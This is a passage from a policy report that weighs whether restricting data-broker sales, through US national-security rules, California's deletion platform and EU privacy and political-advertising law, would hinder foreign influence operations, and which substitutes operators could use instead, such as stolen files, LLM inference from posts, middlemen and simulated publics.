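The Department of Justice gives foreign influence as one of the reasons for its rule, along with espionage, blackmail and the intimidation of dissidents. It argues that AI amplifies the threat, citing the 2020 intelligence assessment about propaganda. It also quotes the 2024 National Counterintelligence Strategy, which lists the data that adversaries want, including "individuals' political affiliations and leanings, hobbies, and interests". The Department did not make any of these a category of sensitive data.

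This is odd if the aim was to stop tailored propaganda. The categories the Department chose make more sense as a defence against spying, since genomes, faces, locations and debts can help to identify or pressure a particular person. Most of the evidence it cites also concerns spying, such as the tracking of American personnel in Germany. Events have since strengthened that case. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) reports that in April 2026 US Central Command confirmed it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. The Data Security Program had been in full effect for six months by then, but the confirmation, as Licata describes it, does not establish where or when the adversaries got the data.

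The Supreme Court has also accepted foreign access to population data as a danger in its own right. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. CBS News reported that the Court found the law "sufficiently tailored" to keep a foreign adversary from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court considered this concern "content agnostic", meaning that it did not depend on what anyone said on the app.

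The decision should help the government if a broker challenges either data law on free-speech grounds. But the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding, which relied on TikTok's scale and its exposure to Chinese control. A broker with a few hundred thousand records could argue that its case is different. The danger of data collection was enough for the Court to uphold the law, so the ruling is not evidence that such data makes propaganda more persuasive.

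### Objections from industry

Technology companies objected mainly to the breadth of the Data Security Program. The trade group CCIA (2024) complained about the combined effect of the draft's definitions of "access" and "covered data transaction". In the final rule, access still includes the ability to view data in any form, and the Department disregards any security measures when it decides whether a company has given access. An American hospital that hires a Chinese firm to maintain its computers therefore comes under the rule, even if it sells no data. The hospital may still hire the firm if it follows federal security requirements, and the same condition applies to companies that take on employees or investors from the six countries.

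The Department estimated that the rule would affect about 4,500 firms and cost a small firm around $32,380 a year and the largest firms $400,460. If every firm that was not small paid the higher figure, the total would be about $311 million a year. A small broker charging 12 cents a record would have to sell about 270,000 records a year to cover that cost. The Department accepted that some firms would have a reason to stop selling data. Their leaving the market may do little harm, given how casually some brokers vetted the Duke team.

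The cost of the rule is easier to defend if the rule works. Most of it falls on companies that try to comply, and they would pay it even if a determined foreign buyer got the data through a reseller. Licata, who supports the program, acknowledges its complexity and wants the Department to issue the licences and advisory opinions that companies need.

### Enforcement so far

On 9 February 2026, the FTC sent warning letters about PADFAA to 13 data brokers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026). In the letter's template, FTC (2026), the agency states that it found the recipient offering information on who serves in the armed forces. It urges the company to review its practices but does not accuse it of selling to an adversary. The FTC did not name the recipients, and it does not appear to have brought a public case under the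 Act since. In March, EPIC suggested that the agency investigate the brokers that had told California about foreign sales.

The Justice Department has done less. In February, Covington's *Efficiencies and Enforcement Trends in CFIUS and Related Regulations* (2026) reported that the law firm knew of no enforcement action under the Data Security Program. In August, Licata was still calling for the first civil cases. Anderson and colleagues wrote that month that enforcement "is active", but they name only private lawsuits.

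EPIC wrote in March that the Department's data security team had been "gutted". A month earlier, Justin Sherman had written in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (2026) that the program had "no clear direction for enforcement". He had worked on the program, but he is also EPIC's scholar in residence, so his account does not independently confirm EPIC's.

Licata is a better second source. He was the first deputy chief responsible for data risk in the section that runs the program, and he writes that the program has "largely remained inert" since the Department published its guidance in April 2025. He points to heavy staff losses in the National Security Division, which houses the program, and to the administration's 2027 budget request, which included no money for the program, although the Department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata helped build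 the program and wants it revived, so he has a stake in the argument, but others have documented the staff losses. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits ‘Unprecedented’ National Security Staffing Challenges* (2026) reported that the division had funding for 321 positions, compared with 434 authorised two years earlier.

None of these sources gives a headcount for the data team itself, and a Department of Justice page from early 2026 still listed a Data Security Unit. "Gutted" seems a fair description of the program's activity, but these sources don't prove that the team has lost most of its staff.

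The rule remains in force, and even a slight risk of punishment might deter a broker. A broker that sold Shenzhen the file on 110,000 people for $13,200 could face a civil penalty of $377,700. Leaving criminal penalties aside, a broker that cared only about money would refuse the sale if it saw more than a 3.5% chance of paying the full penalty. Since there have been no public cases after more than a year, an unscrupulous broker might well put the chance lower. Large brokers with legal departments and other business to protect are more likely to comply anyway.

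Private lawsuits may help enforce the rule. The rule itself gives individuals no right to sue, so plaintiffs are using a federal wiretapping law against Google and the advertising companies Index Exchange and Xandr. That law normally permits an interception if one party to the communication consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that consent is no defense here because sending Americans' data to companies tied to the six countries violates the Data Security Program. Anderson and colleagues report that on 16 June 2026 a court refused to dismiss the case against Index Exchange. If courts accept the plaintiffs' argument, advertising exchanges will have a financial reason to obey the rule whatever happens to the Department's budget.

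### China's limits on its own data

China also restricts exports of its population's data, but its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to transfers to any foreign recipient rather than only to named countries. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in March 2024, most companies need a government security assessment to send abroad personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers usually require a standard contract or a certificate. A company sending non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year needs none of these. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies exporting what the government classifies as important data face stricter rules.

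A Chinese broker with the same kind of file on 90,000 Chinese people would therefore also fall just below a threshold of 100,000. It would still be in a worse position than the American broker, because the law generally requires separate consent from each person before a company sends their data abroad, and few people would agree to the sale of a guess at their politics. The law's examples of sensitive data include religion, health and whereabouts but not political opinion. However, its general definition covers anything whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. If a regulator decided that the guesses met this definition, the broker would also need a security assessment.

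As written, these controls are stricter than the American ones, and a company could not avoid them by selling to a reseller in Singapore. But they have not stopped the data from leaking. In November 2024, security researchers described a black market in which insiders at Chinese technology and telecommunications companies sell access to call records, bank accounts, hotel bookings and phone locations. The Justice Department cites this as evidence of the growing threat from the six countries, but it is better evidence of how hard it is to keep a population's data inside a country. A foreign intelligence service could buy from the same insiders without applying to the Cyberspace Administration.

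## Privacy rules that limit the supply for every buyer

The privacy group EPIC doubts that governments can keep population data from foreign adversaries by banning one buyer at a time. It argues that those adversaries would "have nothing to buy" if brokers could not collect and sell the data.

A foreign buyer can evade the American bans by going through a company in Delaware or a reseller in Singapore. A limit on data collection would still work against such a buyer, because the intermediary cannot pass on a record that no broker ever had. It would also keep those records from buyers in friendly countries, whom the bans hardly affect.

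Few privacy rules in force limit the supply for every buyer. California makes brokers delete records they have already collected, and the EU restricts what political advertisers may do with personal data, but both leave older copies in circulation. A reseller in Singapore that bought a file in July could keep selling it until it went out of date, even if the American broker deleted its own copy in August.

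### How a deletion request works

California's Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, to let residents send a deletion request to every registered data broker at once. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on 1 January 2026. One request now goes to more than 650 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

A user first proves that they live in California, then enters their name, date of birth and postcode. They can add email addresses, phone numbers and the codes that identify their phone, television or car. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that brokers then download hashed versions of these entries, hash their own records in the same way, and look for matches. Companies use the same hashing to join files.

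Since 1 August 2026, a broker that finds a match has had 45 days to delete all its non-exempt data on that person. CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations* requires inferences to be deleted too. The broker must also search again at least every 45 days, stop selling new data about the person, and tell its contractors to delete their copies. If several people match the same details, such as a couple who share an email address, the broker may keep their data but not sell it.

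Carol Novak, the invented voter in Erie, can't use the platform because she lives in Pennsylvania. Suppose she moved to Fresno and sent a request to a broker that held her joined record.

| Field | Original source | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, address | Voter file | Still available as a public record |
| Turnout | Voter file | Still available as a public record |
| Email | Shop's loyalty card | Broker deletes it, shop keeps it |
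| Advertising identifier | Weather app | Broker deletes it, app keeps it |
| "Cares for an elderly parent" | Broker's inference | Broker deletes it |

The platform does not cover voter rolls or vehicle registrations, as Apostol (2026) notes in *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents*. A foreign operator could therefore still learn that Carol often skips elections and send her a letter. To send her a tailored text, it would need the link to her phone and the guess about her parent, which it could no longer buy from this broker.

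The shop and the app keep their copies because Carol gave them her details directly. CalPrivacy's *How DROP works* calls this first-party data, and Carol would have to ask each company separately to delete it. A company that gets such a request can now keep any data about her that it bought from others. A law the governor signed in September will end this exception in January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

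Location histories can also survive a deletion request. A broker that holds only an advertising identifier and coordinates can't match them to a name, birth date and postcode. For the broker to find her records, Carol would have to look up her phone's identifier and enter it, which the platform treats as optional. The files that exposed EU officials' homes in Brussels held this kind of data, without names.

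### How much data has gone

About 325,000 people had signed up by July 2026 and 550,000 by the start of October. By 24 November, more than 600,000 had signed up, and brokers had made an average of more than 200 deletions per user (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). CalPrivacy's October figures show that at least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70% of users.

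This is a large change for the people who signed up, but they are only about 2% of California's roughly 31 million adults and 0.2% of American adults. A file on a million Californian adults would lose about 20,000 records. An operator that paid by the record wouldn't pay for those, so its cost per persuaded person would stay the same. If half the state requested deletion, the operator would reach fewer people, but its cost per persuaded person would rise only if the remaining records became more expensive.

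The platform may do more for someone with a reason to hide. A dissident in Los Angeles who entered her phone's identifier could remove her location history from hundreds of brokers, whether or not her neighbours did the same. But a government looking for her could still get that history from any broker that kept a copy.

None of these figures measures how much data is still on sale or at what price. Brokers can add new people while deleting those who ask. A researcher could repeat the Duke University team's purchases, ordering the same fields for Californians and for people in a state without a deletion law. Comparing the prices and the number of records on offer would bring the researcher closer to an answer.

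### Whether brokers comply

Brokers report the deletion counts themselves. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026), written for a company that makes a privacy app, points out that a broker reports one of four codes for each request, and that "Record deleted" can be accurate even if exempt data and backup copies remain. A broker that deletes a single email address enters the same code as one that deletes a full profile. Independent audits will not start until 2028, and CalPrivacy began formal work on the rules for them only in November.

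Brokers' past behaviour gives some reason for doubt. More than 40% of the 543 brokers examined in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* never answered a request to see personal data. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed the request procedures of 250 brokers and found that over 43% did not let people exercise all their privacy rights. The platform should help with both problems, because users no longer depend on each company's web form or goodwill to submit a request.

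van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, sent deletion and opt-out requests to every registered broker. Most seemed to comply, but a significant fraction did not. The team used invented identities, so the brokers should have had nothing to delete. The experiment is good evidence about whether brokers answer requests, and says little about whether they erase real records. Journalists at The Markup have asked Californians to help them test the platform.

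The penalties are severe on paper. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) fines brokers $200 per request for each day they fail to delete the data. A broker that held records on all 600,000 users and ignored their deletion requests would owe $120 million a day. The fine for failing to register is also $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. An unregistered broker is liable for ignored deletion requests too, but is harder to catch because it has no account on the platform and users see no status for it.

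CalPrivacy has pursued some of these companies. Background Alert, which sold access to public records, registered 250 days late and agreed to stop operating as a broker for three years instead of paying a $50,000 fine, according to *California Privacy Protection Agency ramps up data broker oversight* (2025). The regulator has also found brokers giving false information when they register. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that brokers face the same daily fine for honest mistakes as for lies. Brokers must also disclose sales to China or Russia, though the Delete Act does not forbid such sales.

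### Federal rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders and credit agencies, came close to limiting data sales nationwide. In December 2024 it proposed to treat many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, the legal category for companies that compile credit reports. The law allows those companies to sell reports only for listed purposes, such as lending and checks on job applicants. According to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025), the proposal would have restricted sales for other purposes, including marketing. The restriction would have applied to a propagandist's front company as it would to any other buyer, even if the broker did not know who was behind it.

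The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025. Its acting director, Russell Vought, called the rule "not necessary or appropriate at this time", as The Hill reported in *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*. The industry's trade group, CDIA (2025), had argued that the proposal went beyond the text of the credit reporting law. The objection is serious because a court could have struck down the rule on those grounds, but it concerns the Bureau's powers rather than whether such a limit would work.

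The Federal Trade Commission has acted against individual companies. In 2024 it announced settlements with the location brokers X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. X-Mode's order bars it from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. Mobilewalla had compiled records about people's phones using data from advertising auctions, including auctions it lost. Its order bars it from collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions, but other bidders remain free to do what Mobilewalla did. Gravy's order has an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses.

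Congress considered a broader limit in the American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill that would have restricted companies to collecting the data they needed for a service or another permitted purpose. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Only four states regulate data brokers, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). A federal law could reduce protection in some of those states if it replaced stronger state rules, and CalPrivacy has lobbied against that.

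### Political opinions under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives political opinions the same special protection as health, religion and ethnicity, because exposing these facts can lead to discrimination or persecution. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. The GDPR therefore restricts a broker's guess that a Belgian votes Green, while the American bans do not restrict the same guess about Carol in this way.

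The Databroker Files showed that Europeans' data is on sale despite privacy rules. Much of it starts with a consent pop-up in an app, which may pass the user's data to hundreds of advertising companies. In 2022 Belgium's regulator fined the trade body behind the most common pop-up system €250,000 for breaking the GDPR. The regulation also covers foreign companies that track people in Europe, but a European regulator has little power over a broker with no office or assets there. Even without a political label, a location history can suggest someone's politics if it shows that their phone regularly visits a party's headquarters.

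### Europe's limits on political advertising

A newer EU regulation restricts how political advertisers use data. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900*. According to EUbusiness, the regulation allows political ads to be targeted online only if the data comes from the person who will see the ad and that person has given separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling that uses political opinions, ethnicity or other specially protected data, even with consent.

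A party in Belgium could therefore show ads to a supporter who gave it her email address and agreed to this use. It could not lawfully target her with a file from Acxiom, because she did not give that data to the party. The broker can still sell the file for other purposes, so the rule restricts this use of the data more than it reduces the supply. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising enter into force* notes that brokers can count as providers of political advertising services.

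The regulation also limits foreign sponsors. During the three months before an election or referendum, a company may sell advertising services for that vote only to sponsors who declare themselves eligible, as Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force* explains. EU citizens and some permanent residents qualify. An openly registered foreign agent, like the firm that proposed to reach American churchgoers on Israel's behalf, would have to stop buying these services during that period, but a covert operator can lie in the declaration or pay an eligible citizen to sign it.

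It can also avoid the form by disguising the ad. In 2024, before the new rules applied, the research group AI Forensics estimated that Meta caught fewer than 5% of the undeclared political ads on its platforms in the EU. The rules are even harder to apply to a fake account that posts for free, because they do not cover views that people express in a personal capacity, and the account appears to be a person doing that.

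Meta and Google decided the regulation was too difficult to follow and stopped selling political advertising in the EU before it took effect. This closed the easiest legal way to buy a political audience in Europe. It should also have hindered operators like Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on Facebook's own targeting settings, but only where the platforms recognise an ad as political. A covert campaign can therefore keep advertising until it is caught, even though campaigns that label their ads honestly have lost all access.

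### Speech, fraud checks and cost

In the United States, a restriction on selling data can be a restriction on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. The law singled out one kind of speaker and message. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law with only a few narrow exceptions would have been a different case. This reasoning favours rules like the Delete Act, which apply to every buyer and depend on each person's request, over a rule aimed at political persuasion.

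The European regulation does not govern what political ads say, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out. That answers the charge of censorship better than it answers the practical complaint that lawful campaigns can no longer buy ads on the two largest advertising platforms.

These rules may hurt small campaigns most. A list of the right voters cuts a local candidate's costs as much as a foreign government's. Established parties already have lists of supporters they can ask for consent, while a new party has to build one. A new party can still advertise on websites chosen by subject or town, which requires no personal data. However, Neumann and Tucker's evidence that this works well comes from business buyers, not voters.

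Companies also use brokers' data to check identities and detect fraud. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) puts fraud prevention first among the reasons businesses rely on such services. The Delete Act allows this by letting brokers keep data they reasonably need for security and certain other purposes, but it forbids them to use that data for marketing. The compromise protects fraud checks but reduces privacy somewhat, because a thief or a dishonest employee can still take the retained records.

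Researchers in fields such as public health use brokers' data, which could become less representative of the public if people who ask for deletion differ from those who don't. The distortion should be small, since about 2% of Californian adults have signed up. The voter files that political scientists use to draw samples are exempt.

Brokers object to the expense. A company that joins the platform in January pays $6,000 for its first year, according to PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform*. That equals the revenue from 50,000 records at 12 cents each, enough to matter to a very small broker. Sorting the data probably costs more. Kelley Drye warns in *Getting ready to use the DROP* that deletion will be especially hard where a company has mixed data people gave it directly with data it acquired elsewhere. But handling requests one at a time would be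 expensive too. If each of the 600,000 users had written separately to 650 brokers, the brokers would have had 390 million letters to answer.

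## What operators could use instead, and what restriction would change

Rules that stop brokers from selling a file, or make them delete it, hurt a foreign operator only if the operator has no equally good alternative. This is the sixth premise, and the one critics of the rules doubt most. An operator without a broker could steal data, read public posts, let a platform find the audience, buy through a middleman, ask people about themselves, or test messages on a simulated public.

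### What it means to constrain an operator

A restriction constrains an operator if it leaves the operator worse off than it would have been with the purchased data. Suppose a foreign government wants to reach irregular voters in Pennsylvania before an election. A restriction would prevent the campaign if the government had no other way to find those voters. It would delay the campaign if finding them took longer, and the list would be useless if it arrived after polling day. It could also make the campaign more expensive, because a middleman would charge a fee, or less precise, because more of the messages would go to people who always vote. Or it could push the government into riskier methods, such as hacking a broker, which give investigators more chances to catch it.

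Few restrictions on data prevent an operation outright. A critic who shows that operators could still get the data has shown that a restriction would not prevent an operation, but it may still have other effects.

### Stolen files

No new rule can take back the data stolen from the US government's personnel office or from Equifax. The personnel office theft, revealed in 2015, included completed security clearance forms, which no broker sells. In 2020 the United States charged four members of the Chinese military with the 2017 Equifax theft.

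Some details in these files, such as dates of birth, stay accurate, while others go out of date. If a tenth of people moved house each year, only 39% of the addresses in a 2017 file would still be right in 2026. The true share would be higher because the same people tend to move repeatedly. An operator could correct the addresses with a newer file from a broker, so a ban on sales may reduce the value of data that thieves already have.

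Hackers also target data brokers. In January 2025 hackers said they had broken into the location broker Gravy Analytics, and the company confirmed the breach within days. The hackers posted sample files and threatened to leak the rest unless the company paid by 24 January, according to Sherman (2025), in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*. MacRumors' *Data Broker Hack Exposes Location Info From Millions of iPhone Users* (2025) reported that the intruder used a "misappropriated access key" to enter the company's cloud storage. 404 Media found that the files contained locations harvested from advertising auctions. The breach affected more than 146,000 Norwegian devices, according to TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked*.

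Anyone who visited the Russian forum where the samples appeared could get some of this data without hacking, but the samples were a poor substitute for a subscription. Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers* describes a fragment of about 30 million records, mostly from the first days of January 2025. That is less than 1% of the number of location points in a free sample that a broker gave German reporters, and a few days of data show little of anyone's routine. The hacker claimed to have 10 terabytes, which could hold more than 200 billion records.

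A ban on selling to six countries leaves such files on the broker's servers, where a thief can still take them. Limiting what brokers collect would reduce the data available for sale or theft.

### Public posts

Language models can use what people write online to guess the traits that brokers sell. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the first comprehensive study of this ability, gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. In the best result, the first guess was correct 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of what human readers would have cost.

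Later work shows where the method is weak. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that studies often use clean text chosen because it contains sensitive information, and that people still do much of the preparation. In *GraphProfiler* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues traced each guess to the posts behind it. Removing those posts reduced the model's success far more than removing the same number at random, so someone who never wrote the few revealing posts would be much harder to profile. Politics is also hard to infer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had models profile people from the advertisements they saw, and the best model beat the simple baselines but named the right party only 41.6% of the time.

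Identifying the owner of an anonymous account is harder than guessing their age. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the identifying details and asked the agent to work out who the users were. It correctly identified 67% of them, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6, or 12 to 50 times as much as a 12-cent record from a broker.

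Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. In a test on real interviews from which the publisher had removed some details, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two accounts and asked models to match them. With settings that made 90% of the proposed matches correct, the models found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

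An operator would therefore learn a lot about people who post often and almost nothing about everyone else. Posts do have one advantage over a broker's file. Each profile is attached to a working account, so the operator can reply to the person directly, without knowing their name or relying on the faulty links between voters and phones that Konitzer and Rothschild found. Platforms have made bulk collection harder by limiting automated access or charging for it. But *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models with web access could open profiles themselves, given only a username.

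### Other people's audiences

An operator can also reach an audience that an advertising platform has already assembled. The platform lets it target people by age, place or interest without giving it their names. The Internet Research Agency did this on Facebook. Platforms have since narrowed these options for political ads. According to *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Bateman and Jackson, 2024), Google limited political advertisers in 2019 to targeting by age, gender and general location, and Facebook restricted its options for politics and other sensitive subjects in 2021. These limits don't apply to ads that the platform fails to recognise as political.

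Some online audiences are for sale. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social media accounts on one marketplace, Fameswap, including 4,641 YouTube channels with a total of 823 million subscribers. Sellers were asking a total of $160.4 million for the channels, or about 19 cents per subscriber. This is close to the price of a broker's record, and the buyer also gets a way to reach the person. A channel about hunting or military history also comes with an existing community. But some of the asking prices were plainly inflated, and the researchers could find disclosed amounts for only 1,590 sales, worth $1.16 million in total. Subscribers may also leave if a channel changes its subject, for example from fishing to NATO.

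Operators could also reach people through news outlets, which already have audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that wrote about the war between the United States and Iran. The Russian group apparently controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and the think tank's local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. The Iranian operation used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though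 few readers commented on them.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on an impact scale that runs to 6. It put the Chinese accounts it had banned in June in the lowest category. Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that the Russian or Iranian operation used data on individual readers. Both probably depended mainly on staff and patience, which a ban on data sales would not affect.

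### Middlemen

An operator can get the same file from a front company or a reseller as from the broker, but at more expense and risk. In the earlier example, the operator wanted to reach a tenth of the public and half the names on the list were wrong. Buying that list at 12 cents a name cut the cost per relevant person persuaded from $1,000 to $680. A middleman who added eight cents a name would eliminate that saving for a single ad, although an operator that used each name for several ads could pay more.

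Part of the cost is fixed. If setting up a convincing company costs $20,000, that adds $4 a record to an order for 5,000 people but only 0.2 cents a record to an order for ten million, so a government buying data on a whole population would hardly notice it. The middleman also knows something about its client, and can talk to the police or keep a copy of the order.

### What people tell a chatbot

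Someone who answers a chatbot may explain why they oppose military aid, a reason that no broker's file records. *Beyond Memorization* also examined chatbots that draw out personal details through seemingly harmless questions. Conversation is therefore a good substitute for bought data when tailoring messages, at almost no extra cost once the person is talking. It works poorly for selecting targets, because the operator learns nothing about people until they reply, and very few do.

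A government whose companies run a popular chatbot would not need to search for people to target, because they would already be using the chatbot. Hanhijärvi writes that since 2017, when China passed intelligence and cybersecurity laws, it has been able to use detailed data collected by its companies, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its chatbot for users abroad as well as at home. She does not document any use of DeepSeek conversations for propaganda. The risk also depends on how people use the model, since someone who runs DeepSeek's open model on their own computer sends the company no data.

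### Simulated publics

An operator with no data on individuals can still look for the one message that works best across the whole population. It could test candidate messages on a simulated public, meaning a language model that answers as if it were many different people. Researchers call a simulation of one real person a digital twin. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes digital twins as a cheap way to try out survey materials, but calls their accuracy so far "mixed".

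Simulations do best when they rank options for a familiar public. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. When simulated customers ranked the products by how much people wanted to buy them, their agreement with the human rankings reached about 90% of the consistency people show when they answer the same survey twice. Foreign politics is less promising. In a simulation of a large European survey, the answers for each country were unrelated to the real national averages until the researchers told the model which country it was simulating. The median correlation then rose from -0.03 to 0.52, which is useful but still error-prone.

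Minorities may be harder to simulate. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found only one earlier study that focused on simulating public opinion in Singapore, and its simulation was most accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. An operator interested in Indian Muslims there would be testing messages on a less accurate simulation.

Individuals are harder still to simulate. An early project built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins predicted survey answers 85% as well as the people's own earlier answers did. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that the data behind this result is not public, and reports a much weaker result. Its twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and were only modestly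 more accurate than those of the same model with no personal information. Buying a population file to build a twin of every voter would therefore be a poor investment at present. A real survey may be better value. At the $46 per respondent that China's state broadcaster was prepared to pay, surveying 1,000 people would cost $46,000.

### The argument that restriction is futile

These substitutes support an argument that restricting data sales is pointless:

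1. An operator can steal population data or use what others have stolen.
2. Language models can infer the same traits from public posts.
3. Advertising platforms will find the audience without handing over any data.
4. Middlemen will sell whatever is left.
5. Together, these sources are about as good and as cheap as the bought file.

If all five are true, a ban costs honest companies money and costs the operator nothing.

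Few organisations can break into a credit agency, so the first step describes large intelligence services better than hired firms or activists. Others must wait for a leak. Its timing depends on the thief, and its contents depend on which company had weak security, so an operator planning for a November election cannot count on a useful one.

Inference from posts fails for people who post little, and those may be the people an operator most wants to reach. Someone who argues about military aid every day has probably made up their mind, while an irregular voter with no strong opinion may never have posted about it.

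A platform can see who is advertising and stop them. It also keeps a record of the payments, which investigators can use later. An operator that sends letters to a bought list of postal addresses faces no such check.

Middlemen weaken a ban, but they charge a fee, and the eight-cent example shows that a moderate fee can make a list not worth buying. The last step of the argument therefore doesn't hold in general, because a free substitute may cover the wrong people, and one that covers the right people may cost 50 times as much.

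Defenders of the futility argument can reply that a government can use every source at once and doesn't need any particular voter. If an old stolen file still gives the right address for 39% of the public, and a fifth of everyone else posts enough to profile, the government can reach about half the public without a broker, which is plenty for a propaganda campaign. The price of inference is also falling. If it fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate for AI tests, a correct identification would cost about 12 to 46 cents by early 2027, close to what brokers charge for a record. Platforms also often miss political ads that sponsors don't declare.

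The strongest part of the futility argument is that many operators could do without personal data. In the British experiments, personal data made conversations only about 5% more persuasive, so an operator that lost its file could send everyone the same good message and be nearly as persuasive. For mass persuasion, then, the argument is roughly right that restriction would change little, mainly because the purchased data added little persuasive power in the first place, and much less because operators could find substitutes.

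The reply is much weaker for location data. A ministry official who posts nothing online cannot hide that her phone spends every night at the same house. If an intelligence service can't buy that information, it has to hack a phone company, pay an insider or have someone follow her. These methods are all slower than opening a file and can go wrong. A leak like the one from Gravy Analytics might include her phone, but probably for only a few days, and only if she used an app that supplied the leaked data. A ban that brokers obeyed would therefore constrain this operation but could not prevent it.

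### Controls at other steps

A ban on data sales does not affect operators who get their data elsewhere. Controls on delivery apply to all of them, because operators need accounts or advertisements to use a list online, whether they bought it or stole it.

Fake accounts are cheap in most countries. Platforms usually check a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and sellers with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for a fee. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices for a year and found averages of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. If a platform closed each fake account after it had contacted 100 people, verification would add about a quarter of a cent per person at the American price. At the Japanese price it would add about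 five cents, which is what a campaign pays to show one unskippable video ad.

One country can't raise the price of account verification on its own, because an operator can use a British number to open an account that addresses Japanese users. This works less well where other users can see the number. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports average verification prices of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.08 for Facebook and $0.10 for X. Photo ID rules also make it harder for dissidents to keep an anonymous phone.

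Platforms can remove fake accounts after they appear. Bateman and Jackson found only fragmentary evidence that this reduces an operation's influence, although continuous removal might burden operators somewhat. Removal also takes a lot of staff. Facebook reportedly had hundreds of people working on foreign influence and misinformation in 2021, and a Twitter employee thought the company would need two years to build a team that could make operations more expensive. Investigators also concentrate on North America and Europe, so the same work would probably catch less in Bolivia.

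Checking who is behind an advertisement would constrain operators that depend on paid targeting. An operator could evade the check, like a ban on data sales, by paying a local citizen to sign the form. But there would be fewer companies to police, because a small number of platforms sell most online ads, while California alone has more than 500 registered data brokers. The check would not stop an operator from placing articles in a real newspaper under an invented journalist's name.

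AI companies can ban propagandists' accounts, but doing so seldom deprives them of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the Russians whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around its block on Russia. The Russians it banned in October had done the same. Hanhijärvi points out that operators linked to China also have capable domestic models.

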